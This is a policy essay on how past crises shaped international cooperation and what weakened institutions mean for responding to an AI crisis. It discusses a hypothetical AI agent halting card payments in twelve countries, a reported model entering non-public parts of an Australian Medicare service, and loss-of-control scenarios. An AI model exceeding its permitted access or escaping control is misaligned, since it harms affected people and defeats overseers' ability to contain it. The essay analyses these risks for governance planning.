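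WannaCry, their third case, is also a poor fit. In their view, the attack led to little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms. But a UN group of experts on state behaviour in cyberspace met five weeks after the attack and failed because its members disagreed about the law. Wilkinson and colleagues also credit WannaCry with helping to clarify that hospitals and other critical infrastructure are off limits, but the UN norm dates from 2015, so the attack can at most have reinforced it.

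Another difficulty is that the list changes within their paper. To explain 2008, they keep authority but replace the other conditions with equally shared harm, existing capacity and a clear understanding of the cause. Later they say that the most promising crises harm all major powers equally and occur in fields where people already trust technical experts. Equal harm cannot be necessary, because Chernobyl's fallout did far more damage in Europe than in the United States, which supported the treaties anyway. Trusted experts seem more important, since specialists in banking, aviation and software security kept working together through crises in which their governments were often at odds.

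### Five conditions for a warning shot

The essay on warning shots that credited the IAEA with the quick response to Chernobyl lists slightly different conditions. It finds that an event is most likely to lead to an international agreement if a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political incentives align and a solution is ready. The table's columns closely follow these five conditions, and only Chernobyl fully meets them all.

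The essay's other main example of success is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Scientists discovered the hole over Antarctica in 1985. By then the UN Environment Programme had set up a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for the gases responsible. DuPont had opposed regulation, so this is an example of how interests can change before a crisis without any change in the institution.

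The five conditions explain why Three Mile Island and Fukushima produced no treaty, and they would have predicted the weak response to the AI attacks of 2026. They explain Bretton Woods less well, because governments created strong institutions there although the existing ones had mostly collapsed. They would also have predicted a weaker response to SARS than the one that followed. The essay says that SARS led to no new binding treaty, but the 2005 health regulations bind WHO's members, even though the organisation had limited capacity when the disease appeared.

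Neither the five conditions nor the four factors include how much a rule requires. Chernobyl met all five conditions partly because the treaties required very little of governments. If the same governments had negotiated over reactor design that summer, their interests would probably have diverged and the texts would not have been ready. Leaving out the content of the agreement makes Chernobyl look like a better model for AI than it is.

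### Whether power matters more than institutions

Many scholars think the important question is whether a powerful country is willing to lead. *The Irony of Global Economic Governance* (Drezner, 2012) compares the 1930s with 2008 and finds that the leading country was much more powerful in 2008. Britain tried to lead the gold standard with 4% of the world's gold. In 2010 the United States accounted for 25% of global capital markets, and countries with large dollar reserves, such as China, had interests tied to America's.

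Drezner credits power, but also a denser set of institutions and broader agreement among economists. Two years later, *The System Worked* (2014) tentatively concluded that people had underestimated both American power and the resilience of free-market ideas.

Comparing finance with trade after 2008 helps separate the effects of a leading country's power from those of institutions, because the United States led on finance but did little on trade. Its share of world imports had fallen from 18.1% in 2001 to 12.3% a decade later, the president's special authority to negotiate trade deals had expired, and the Doha round of global trade talks had stalled. Yet trade barriers did not go up as they did in the 1930s, which suggests that institutions can have some effect without a leader.

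Within six months, 17 of the G20's 20 members had broken their promise not to restrict trade. But according to Drezner, protectionist measures affected less than 0.8% of world trade in the first year after the peak of the crisis, and 0.2% in 2010. He partly credits the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose system for settling disputes kept working. Floating exchange rates probably helped as well.

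Institutions seem able to keep existing rules in place without much leadership. There is less evidence that they can produce demanding new rules without it. Regulators negotiated Basel III in two years, after spending more than six on Basel II, while the Doha round of trade talks never recovered.

A powerful country can also block cooperation even when the institution is healthy. The United States and Russia blocked the Swiss amendment on reactor safety. The IMF was about 25 years old when the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, and it could not save the system it had been created to run. Drezner lists several crises that did not lead the major powers to cooperate at the time, including the end of that system, the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the failure of Europe's exchange rate system in the early 1990s.

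Two of the cases show the limits of this kind of power. Other regulators grounded the 737 MAX while the FAA still considered it safe, and WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement after the United States had announced its withdrawal from the organization. How much a reluctant power matters depends on whether it controls something the others need. Europe could close its airspace to the plane without American consent, but WHO's members cannot make American companies export vaccines.

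On this evidence, power explains more than institutions do about whether governments adopt burdensome new rules, but less about whether they follow existing ones.

### Whether capacity is only a symptom

Countries that want to cooperate on a subject tend to build strong institutions for it and to respond well when a crisis comes. Strong institutions and good responses would therefore occur together even if the institutions made no difference. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised*, raise a similar doubt about the IMF, the World Bank and the WTO, which had American support and "may have simply manifested state power in institutional form".

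The nuclear accidents support this argument, because the IAEA was capable throughout and the results still followed the interests of the leading nuclear states.

Debre and Dijkstra found that international organisations with more staff responded more actively to COVID-19, but they did not control for how much governments had valued each organisation before the pandemic, which could explain both a large staff and an active response. They did find some signs that large secretariats could take on new work even without formal power to propose policy. If so, staff sometimes acted on their own initiative rather than just carrying out their members' wishes.

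Better evidence comes from cases where capacity that existed for another reason affected what governments or regulators could do in a crisis. EASA employed engineers and test pilots because it certified European aircraft, and in 2017 it was still extending its trust in the FAA. The European Commission had the staff and procedures to buy vaccines for 27 countries because governments had given it large responsibilities in other fields. The League of Nations' economists were still studying currencies in Princeton after the League had lost its political purpose.

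Institutions can also outlast the interests that created them. *What kills international organisations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021) counts 561 intergovernmental organisations created between 1815 and 2006, of which 216 (39%) no longer exist. The risk of an organisation ending is highest in its first 30 years, lower between 30 and 50, and stable from about 50. Large organisations are especially durable. In a sample of 150, governments have dissolved only four with large bureaucracies since 1815 (The Loop, *Trump’s ‘America First’ approach has targeted international institutions*). An old organisation may therefore have experts and procedures that its members would not agree to pay for if they were starting again.

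The argument that capacity is a symptom seems about half right. Interests largely determine whether governments want joint rules, and no amount of IAEA staff would have changed what governments wanted in 2015. But capacity affects how quickly governments can act, how many take part and whether they can check what they are told. Those effects can be large, as in EASA's separate review of the 737 MAX.

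### Whether collapse clears the way

Some evidence suggests that institutional collapse can be useful. The IMF's official history says the Fund was "forged from failure". Just Security points out that governments negotiated the IAEA while still feeling the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Death of international organizations*, an earlier study by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, found that states often prefer creating new bodies to reforming old ones. Weakening an old body might help if it mainly gives reluctant members a place to say no.

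The London conference of 1933 is a good test of this idea, because international financial institutions were weak then too. Governments failed to agree in 1933 and succeeded in 1944, so weak institutions cannot explain the difference. By 1944 the United States was dominant and wanted an agreement, and Germany and Japan did not take part. The war had removed vetoes held by governments, which the decline of the League had not done.

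The founders of the IMF did not start from nothing either. In *The League of Nations and the Foreshadowing of the International Monetary Fund*, Pauly argues against the impression that the post-war organisations were entirely new.

Shocks also destroy institutions without replacing them. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that outside shocks have been a leading immediate cause of the closure of international organisations since 1815, and that closure rates were highest in the 1930s and 1940s. After Germany withdrew from four river conventions in November 1936, the commissions for the Elbe, the Oder and the Danube never met again, though the Rhine commission still exists. Organisations were most likely to close if they were new, small or decentralised. The network of AI security institutes is all three, although it is too informal to count as an organisation in her data.

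A reluctant member leaving is more likely to help than a whole institution collapsing. Cihon and colleagues note that negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States left anyway. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement without needing that kind of concession in the final vote. But the countries that remain can only bind themselves. An AI agreement without the United States or China would leave out many of the leading developers, so losing either country would usually do more harm than good.

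Budget cuts don't have even this advantage. If the IAEA had lost half its staff in 2014, the United States and Russia would still have opposed the Swiss amendment, and the agency would have been worse at its other work.

### What thirteen cases cannot settle

Thirteen cases are too few to separate the effects of the five conditions. The conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations never appear in the table. The cases are also not independent. Three involve the same nuclear agency, two involve WHO, and officials in 2008 had studied what their predecessors did in the 1930s.

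Famous crises are also over-represented. People who write about AI often choose Chernobyl because it led to treaties, and few of them discuss the exchange rate crisis of the early 1990s. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni similarly complains that scholars of institutions have written a great deal about why NATO, for example, survived the end of the Cold War, but have seldom compared it with alliances that dissolved. Studying mainly survivors and well-known successes makes institutions look stronger than they are.

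Hindsight creates a bias in the same direction, because a body that performed well will seem to have been strong all along. Drezner admits that before 2008, complaints about "sclerotic international institutions" and declining American power seemed reasonable. Someone filling in the table in 2007 might have rated financial capacity as partial, especially since the Federal Reserve had let most of its swap lines lapse. With that change, only the three nuclear cases would count as strong, and only one of them led to a treaty.

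The cases provide even less evidence about institutions in decline, because there is reasonable evidence that relevant capacity had been falling before only three of the shocks. Cooperation between central banks had weakened for about four years before 1931, the FAA's supervision had not kept up with delegation before the 737 MAX crashes, and CISA had lost more than a quarter of its staff before the PHP emergency. Governments split in 1931, while regulators and cyber agencies mostly acted together in the other two cases.

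In those two cases, unlike in 1931, other bodies had enough capacity to do the work. EASA had its own engineers, and private companies and volunteers repaired PHP. In 1931, the central banks that could have helped were short of reserves, unwilling to lend or subject to political conditions. Decline in one body therefore seems survivable when others can replace what it has lost. That conclusion rests on three cases, and neither of the two successes required governments to agree on costly new rules.

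### One central body or several

A central AI body might not be the best result, even if a crisis made one possible. Cihon and colleagues treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is fairly centralised under the WTO, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

A central body has more influence over governments and other organisations than several separate ones. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. A single body is also easier to take part in. Poorer countries and charities cannot send experts to every meeting when a dozen organisations are discussing AI, and those organisations have to compete for the same specialists.

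The main drawbacks are slowness, brittleness and capture. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%, while the 125 parties to the trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be especially slow because a few countries have much more at stake than others and companies know more than governments. Delay is mainly a problem when countries are creating a body or negotiating a large package, and less so for short texts like the Chernobyl conventions.

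A brittle institution cannot adapt when what it governs changes. If a single AI body fails, everything it was responsible for suffers at once, and the failure may discredit later attempts. If it survives but does little, it may block something better. Governments can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to renegotiate the rules or by giving them an end date. LawAI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, which describes a book on the subject, also warns that many approaches to AI governance will be too static unless they adapt to changes in technology, law and politics.

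A regulatory body is captured when it comes to serve those it is supposed to control. A single body gives lobbyists a single target, but a fragmented system has a similar weakness, because the richest companies and states can afford to send people to every forum. In the case of the 737 MAX, the FAA depended heavily on Boeing, and an AI body that relied on developers for its evidence would have the same problem. The consequences would have been worse if no other regulator had been able to examine the aircraft, which is a reason not to rely on a single regulator.

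Fragmentation leaves gaps and lets rules contradict each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons because they do not destroy ozone, although they are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase them down under the protocol until 2016. No organisation had the authority to settle the conflict between protecting the ozone layer and protecting the climate.

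It also allows forum shopping, in which states choose the body most likely to give them what they want. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then into the trade system, over the protests of developing countries. But forum shopping can also get around a deadlock, as when supporters of a landmine ban negotiated a separate treaty because UN talks were moving too slowly. Powerful countries have used the tactic most successfully, so it would probably help the United States and China more often than anyone trying to restrain them.

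Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be worthwhile, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Most experts no longer expect a single body soon. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that many people expected overlapping institutions, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* argues that the debate turned in 2025 from global coherence to fragmented regulation. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a discussion whose participants agreed that fragmentation can cause problems unless people deliberately map and coordinate the different rules.

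The cases suggest that a central body is more useful for some tasks than others. It helps most with receiving warnings and presenting every government with the same text, as the IAEA did in 1986. Some duplication helps when judging whether a product is safe, because a second regulator can catch what the first missed. Enforcement has mostly stayed with national authorities, since they control access to their own markets.

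Cihon and colleagues propose testing whether separate bodies are enough by monitoring whether their rules conflict, whether they take steps to work together and whether they fill gaps without being told to. By December 2026, the record on AI was mixed. The United States and the EU were in open conflict over penalties for X. Ten governments had agreed on guidance for testing models, and METR was examining incidents at more than one developer. But no body had created a worldwide duty to report serious AI incidents, the most obvious gap, even though several declarations that autumn called for governments or companies to share such information.

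## What weakened institutions imply for a future AI crisis

Past crises suggest that governments' interests largely determine whether they want joint rules, while institutions affect how quickly and widely they act. A small model shows how interests and institutions might combine after an AI crisis, and why a worse disaster won't always make up for weaker institutions.

### When a shock is enough

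Suppose a government is deciding whether to join a common response to a crisis, such as a shared rule for AI agents with access to payment systems. It joins if

$$pB - C > D$$

Here $p$ is the government's confidence that others will join, $B$ the benefit if they do, $C$ the cost of joining, and $D$ the gain from acting alone. The government joins if $p$ is greater than $(C + D)/B$. Working institutions raise $p$ because they let each government see what the others have promised and whether they kept earlier promises. The table uses $p = 0.5$ for working institutions and $p = 0.2$ for weak ones. All the numbers are illustrative.

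| Situation | B | C | D | Confidence needed | Working institutions (0.5) | Weak institutions (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | Stays out | Stays out |
| Shock doubles the benefit | 20 | 6 | 0 | 0.3 | Joins | Stays out |
| Shock also makes acting alone attractive | 20 | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | Stays out | Stays out |
| Enormous shock | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0.15 | Joins | Joins |
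| Doubled benefit, undemanding rule | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | Joins | Joins |

Before the shock, the government stays out even if institutions work well. If a shock doubles the benefit, the government needs only half as much confidence to join. It then joins if institutions work, but still stays out if they are weak.

But a shock can also make acting alone more attractive, as in 2020, when governments kept masks for their own hospitals. After an AI disaster, a government might want to keep its best models and chips to itself. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the gain from acting alone rises to 6, the confidence needed returns to 0.6, and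 the government stays out in both cases.

Governments can sometimes coordinate even when institutions are weak. If the benefit of coordinating quadruples, a confidence of 0.2 is enough, which may be roughly what happened at Bretton Woods during the Second World War. Governments can also agree on rules that are easy to follow, such as the duty to warn other countries of nuclear accidents, adopted after Chernobyl.

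Among other things, the model leaves out that each government's confidence depends on everyone else's, so doubt can be self-fulfilling. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough between them to avert a climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much was enough, even among those who preferred to cooperate. The experiments varied what players knew about the danger, not the strength of any institution, so they support the model only indirectly. Weak institutions could also reduce $B$, since a government that doesn't know what caused a disaster can't tell whether a joint rule would prevent another.

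### The payments outage with working and weakened bodies

In the imagined four-day outage described earlier, an American developer's AI agent, running in an Irish data centre, breaks a payments company's software and stops card payments in twelve countries. Most of the damage is in Brazil and Indonesia.

The payments company notices the failures within minutes, but finding the cause takes longer. The company has records of what changed in its software, the developer has the agent's instructions and reasoning, and the data centre has the network traffic. If institutions work, the developer must give its logs to an AI security institute on the first day, and several institutes reproduce the fault by the third. If institutions have weakened, the developer's lawyers spend a week deciding what to release, and an institute with half its former staff can't check the summary it receives.

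Rival explanations can take hold within a week. Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that Americans lost access to bank accounts, flights and email in quick succession in November 2026, although the outages were probably unconnected. Senior officials had to counter speculation ranging from malicious actors to unchecked AI, according to Kitson (2026) in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*. In the imagined outage, Brazil might blame the American developer while Washington suspects a Chinese attack.

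Working institutions could get central banks, cyber agencies and AI institutes from all twelve countries onto one call within a day. Without them, G7 finance ministers might hold a call that leaves out Brazil and Indonesia, while China offers those two countries help through its new AI organisation, WAICO, of which both are members. The two groups would then have different accounts of what had happened.

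In the prepared world, officials only have to settle a few disputed clauses in their draft rule, so ministers could have a text within two months. In the other world, each government writes its own rule. Brazil bans foreign agents from its payment systems, the EU opens an investigation, and the United States asks developers to hire more auditors. These measures soon become hard to reverse. Brazilian software companies, for example, would lobby to keep the ban.

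The developer then announces that it has fixed the agent. If institutions are working, engineers from several institutes test the fix with colleagues from Brazil and Indonesia, and the other governments accept the result. If institutions have been weakened, the United States accepts the developer's claim without testing it. Brazil can test only the version on sale, which may not be the one that failed.

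Enforcement would differ less, because national regulators would do it in either case. But a developer that breaks a rule applied by all twelve countries could lose access to all their markets, whereas if only Brazil is strict, the developer can leave Brazil and keep selling elsewhere.

Small losses in several of the five functions could together do a lot of damage. If each function had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all five would work about 59% of the time. At 70% each, all five would work about 17% of the time. In practice the functions are not independent, and a response can sometimes survive the failure of one, so these figures only illustrate how losses can add up.

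Even good institutions would have difficulty handling a crisis caused by an AI agent. An agent can change thousands of systems before the first official joins a call, so these institutions would mostly help prevent the next outage rather than stop the current one. To limit the damage in the first hour, someone would need the authority to switch the agent off without waiting for a meeting.

Companies also hold much of the evidence. OpenAI said one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. Australian officials could check their own servers, but only OpenAI would have the full record of what the model was trying to do.

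If an AI agent accidentally halted card payments in twelve countries, its logs could help a military do the same on purpose. The US government might therefore classify the logs, even if foreign institutes had a right to see them, and that could stop the investigation altogether. In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reports. Bessent said that competition would not affect this agreement. But it does not appear to give either country a way to inspect the other's systems, and the United States moved that same week to further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

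### Substitutes for weak global bodies

If global bodies can't organise a response, small groups of states probably will. Allies that already share intelligence could send a joint technical team within days. Chatham House thinks the network of AI institutes would be the best host for such teams, with existing groups such as the G7, the EU or the Five Eyes intelligence partners as a foundation.

Countries outside the group may not believe its findings. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a wider shift towards coalitions based on capabilities and economic interests, such as the American-led "Pax Silica" partnership on supply chains. Such a coalition might be very good at cutting off a dangerous system's supply of chips, but it would be less successful at persuading the countries it excludes. Including a country such as Switzerland or Singapore, which could provide a neutral venue, might help.

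Sector regulators are another substitute, and they may be the best one for the payments outage. They know the companies involved and already have legal powers over them. The Financial Stability Board could extend its existing arrangements for crisis coordination to financial shocks caused by AI. But if the same agent also maintains software for hospitals, a financial regulator might not think to look there, and it may have no power over the developer.

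Developers can act fastest. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off in minutes and warn its competitors about the fault. But it makes that decision with its revenue at stake, and it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Competition also weakens promises made beforehand. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has allowed for lowering its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Chatham House wants companies to agree in advance on who does what in a crisis, but concedes that the current climate is very unfavourable for this.

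Finally, governments could use national emergency powers. Chatham House recommends powers to demand data quickly, restrict a system for a limited time and activate international contacts, all taking effect automatically when predefined conditions are met. These could supply the missing authority to switch a system off in the first hour, but their effect depends on where the system is. Ireland could order the data centre to disconnect the agent and the United States could order the developer to withdraw it, but Brazil could only block it at home.

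A government could also abuse these powers, for example by declaring an AI emergency to silence critics or take control of a company's models. Chatham House therefore wants court oversight and strict transparency. Adding an expiry date would also be sensible. Automatic triggers leave officials less room for abuse, but a badly chosen one could shut down systems that hospitals need. Strong emergency powers also raise $D$ in the model, because they make it easier to act alone. Requiring governments to consult other affected countries within a day or two would partly offset that.

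### Draft treaties and crisis mandates

Chatham House wants governments to draft agreements before a crisis. Each agreement would have a fixed core and optional parts to suit different events, and existing bodies would enforce it. Its example is the 2016 amendment that phases down hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol. An American-led draft had been ready for years before governments agreed to it. A draft makes negotiation easier and shows each government what the others might accept, but it does not change what governments want. The Swiss amendment on reactor safety failed even though its text was clear.

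Most existing proposals for AI treaties are demanding. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023. Most would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but the suggested limits run from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would let a network of AI institutes pause development above a limit if the risks were unacceptable.

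This would give the institutes real authority, but the leading AI powers would have to give up a great deal, and the institutes might struggle to justify a pause. Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote the British institute's 2024 statement that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. A much shorter draft would have a better chance after a crisis. It could require each government to make developers preserve evidence, to name an official whom other governments can reach at any hour, and to warn any country that may be affected by an incident.

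Chatham House also proposes formal crisis roles for the AI institutes. They are a reasonable choice because they already test models together and have agreements with developers. But they would need staff on call at night, secure facilities for handling a model that has misbehaved, and a legal right to logs. Without these, a crisis mandate could do harm by leading ministers to expect answers the institutes can't provide. The institutes would also be investigating companies they rely on for voluntary access, so a legal right to evidence is probably more useful than the mandate.

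### Hotlines and incident reports

Governments have made the most visible progress on hotlines. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States and China would also share methods for testing advanced models. But EconoTimes found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the two countries' incident channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

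Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis begins. Regular test calls about minor incidents would be an easy way to form that habit. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A hotline requires little from either government, so this disagreement need not prevent one. The two presidents could settle some of the details when they meet again, which they are due to do at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. But even a good hotline between Washington and Beijing would not keep other countries, such as Brazil and Indonesia, informed.

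Incident reporting could reach more countries, but only if the rules cover the right incidents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed a sequence of eight tests for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. The tests include whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm was, whether it could cross borders and whether the incident was a near miss. They applied the tests to ten documented cases and some variations on them. Five cases called for international coordination, two for an alert and three for no international response. One of the three involved military targeting, which the framework excludes because existing laws also exclude it.

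The framework worked best for sudden, severe incidents with a clear link to AI. It worked less well for harm that builds up from many small cases, such as the Grok images, which reached about 6,700 an hour at their peak. Grouping the images let the researchers treat the case as severe. But they report that the case did not reach the required level in any single category of their severity scale, so the result seems to have depended partly on their judgement.

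Gomez and colleagues find that both the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, mostly require harm before a developer has to report anything. Some of California's thresholds are also very high, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The payments outage might not qualify, since most of the loss would be missed sales rather than property damage. The EU's separate rules for financial companies have lower thresholds, such as a disruption that lasts more than 24 hours or affects over 100,000 clients, which a four-day outage could easily exceed.

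They recommend that a few kinds of event, including a developer's loss of control over a model, should trigger an international response even before any harm is known. Health regulations already treat smallpox this way. Such a rule would probably have covered the AI attacks on outside systems in 2026, most of which caused little known damage.

There may be some common ground for this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that the EU and the United States have been moving towards rapid reporting and graded responses on principles similar to China's. Under the EU's voluntary code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report. But staff still have to read the reports, and America's vulnerability database shows that a good reporting system can quickly overwhelm them.

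### Planning for capabilities instead of predictions

An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans for it did not fit a virus that spread without symptoms. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that governments could make the same mistake with AI by preparing for whichever crisis seems most likely. It starts instead from what a government would need to be able to do across many possible crises.

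They collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, which gave eight combinations. They did this to avoid a bias like that of an earlier American planning exercise, in which 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism.

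Each capability in the study combines an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For every scenario, raters decide whether the response needs the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply any decision rule to the results. A "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which a capability applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and has no severe side effects.

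The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. Joint international action and mobilising a government's own institutions ranked near the top under most rules. But under a rule that counted only decisive measures, containing a deployed model qualified in 32% of scenarios, the highest share, and mobilising institutions in just 4%. Coordination seems to help in most crises without being enough to stop them. Governments would also need the technical means to contain a model.

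All but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation. The gap between what a response needed and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control but 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies can do more. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so losing any one of them could make the response fail.

Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative, with good reason. The research team did the rating itself, and nobody has much experience of such crises. The decision rules also agree partly by design, because four of the five require the same minimum effectiveness score and the fifth requires a higher one. More importantly, the method assumes a generically competent government, so it can't show how much budget cuts or lost staff have weakened a real one. A government could check its own capacity against the same list every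 year, which would reveal decay before a crisis did.

The easiest steps they recommend are to choose a lead institution for each type of crisis and to check that its contacts with developers and allied regulators still work. In a separate paper, Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies and government agencies file their plans for particular scenarios. Participants might also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act. In the model, the registry would raise $p$ directly, because each participant could see what the others intended. But a public authority would have to run it, and governments are unlikely to file anything that reveals their military plans. A few allies could start with a simpler version that covered only civilian systems.

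### Prevention and rushed rules

One objection to crisis planning is that it takes money and attention away from prevention. Mengesha agrees that prevention should remain the priority for the worst risks, but argues that it will sometimes fail. If safeguards had a 99% chance of stopping each dangerous failure, the chance that at least one of 100 independent failures got through would be about 63%. He also finds that existing policies focus heavily on prevention, so an extra hour of work may now do more good if spent on crisis response.

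The objection still has some force. The same few engineers might have to do both jobs, and a developer might release a risky model sooner if it expected governments to clean up afterwards. Some disasters could also be so bad that no response would help. It therefore makes sense to begin with measures that serve both purposes. Reports of near misses help developers fix faults before anyone gets hurt, and access to logs helps regulators both before and after an accident. Planning that serves only to produce a treaty after a disaster is a weaker use of scarce staff.

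Another objection is that frightened governments will write bad rules and then be stuck with them. Wilkinson and colleagues share this worry but see it as a reason to prepare, since a crisis will probably produce rules whether or not anyone has thought about them beforehand. Drafting rules before a crisis gives critics time to find mistakes, but it also gives developers time to shape the text in their favour. A draft may also suit the wrong crisis, as Britain's influenza plans did.

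Drafters can limit the damage by separating duties that are likely to last from technical details that are not. A duty to preserve evidence after an incident would make sense for almost any AI system. A limit on training computation could be out of date within a year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues recommend revising such limits as often as every couple of months. Governments could put these limits in an annex that expires unless the parties renew it. But a powerful country could easily let an inconvenient rule lapse this way, so the basic duties to warn others and preserve evidence should not expire.
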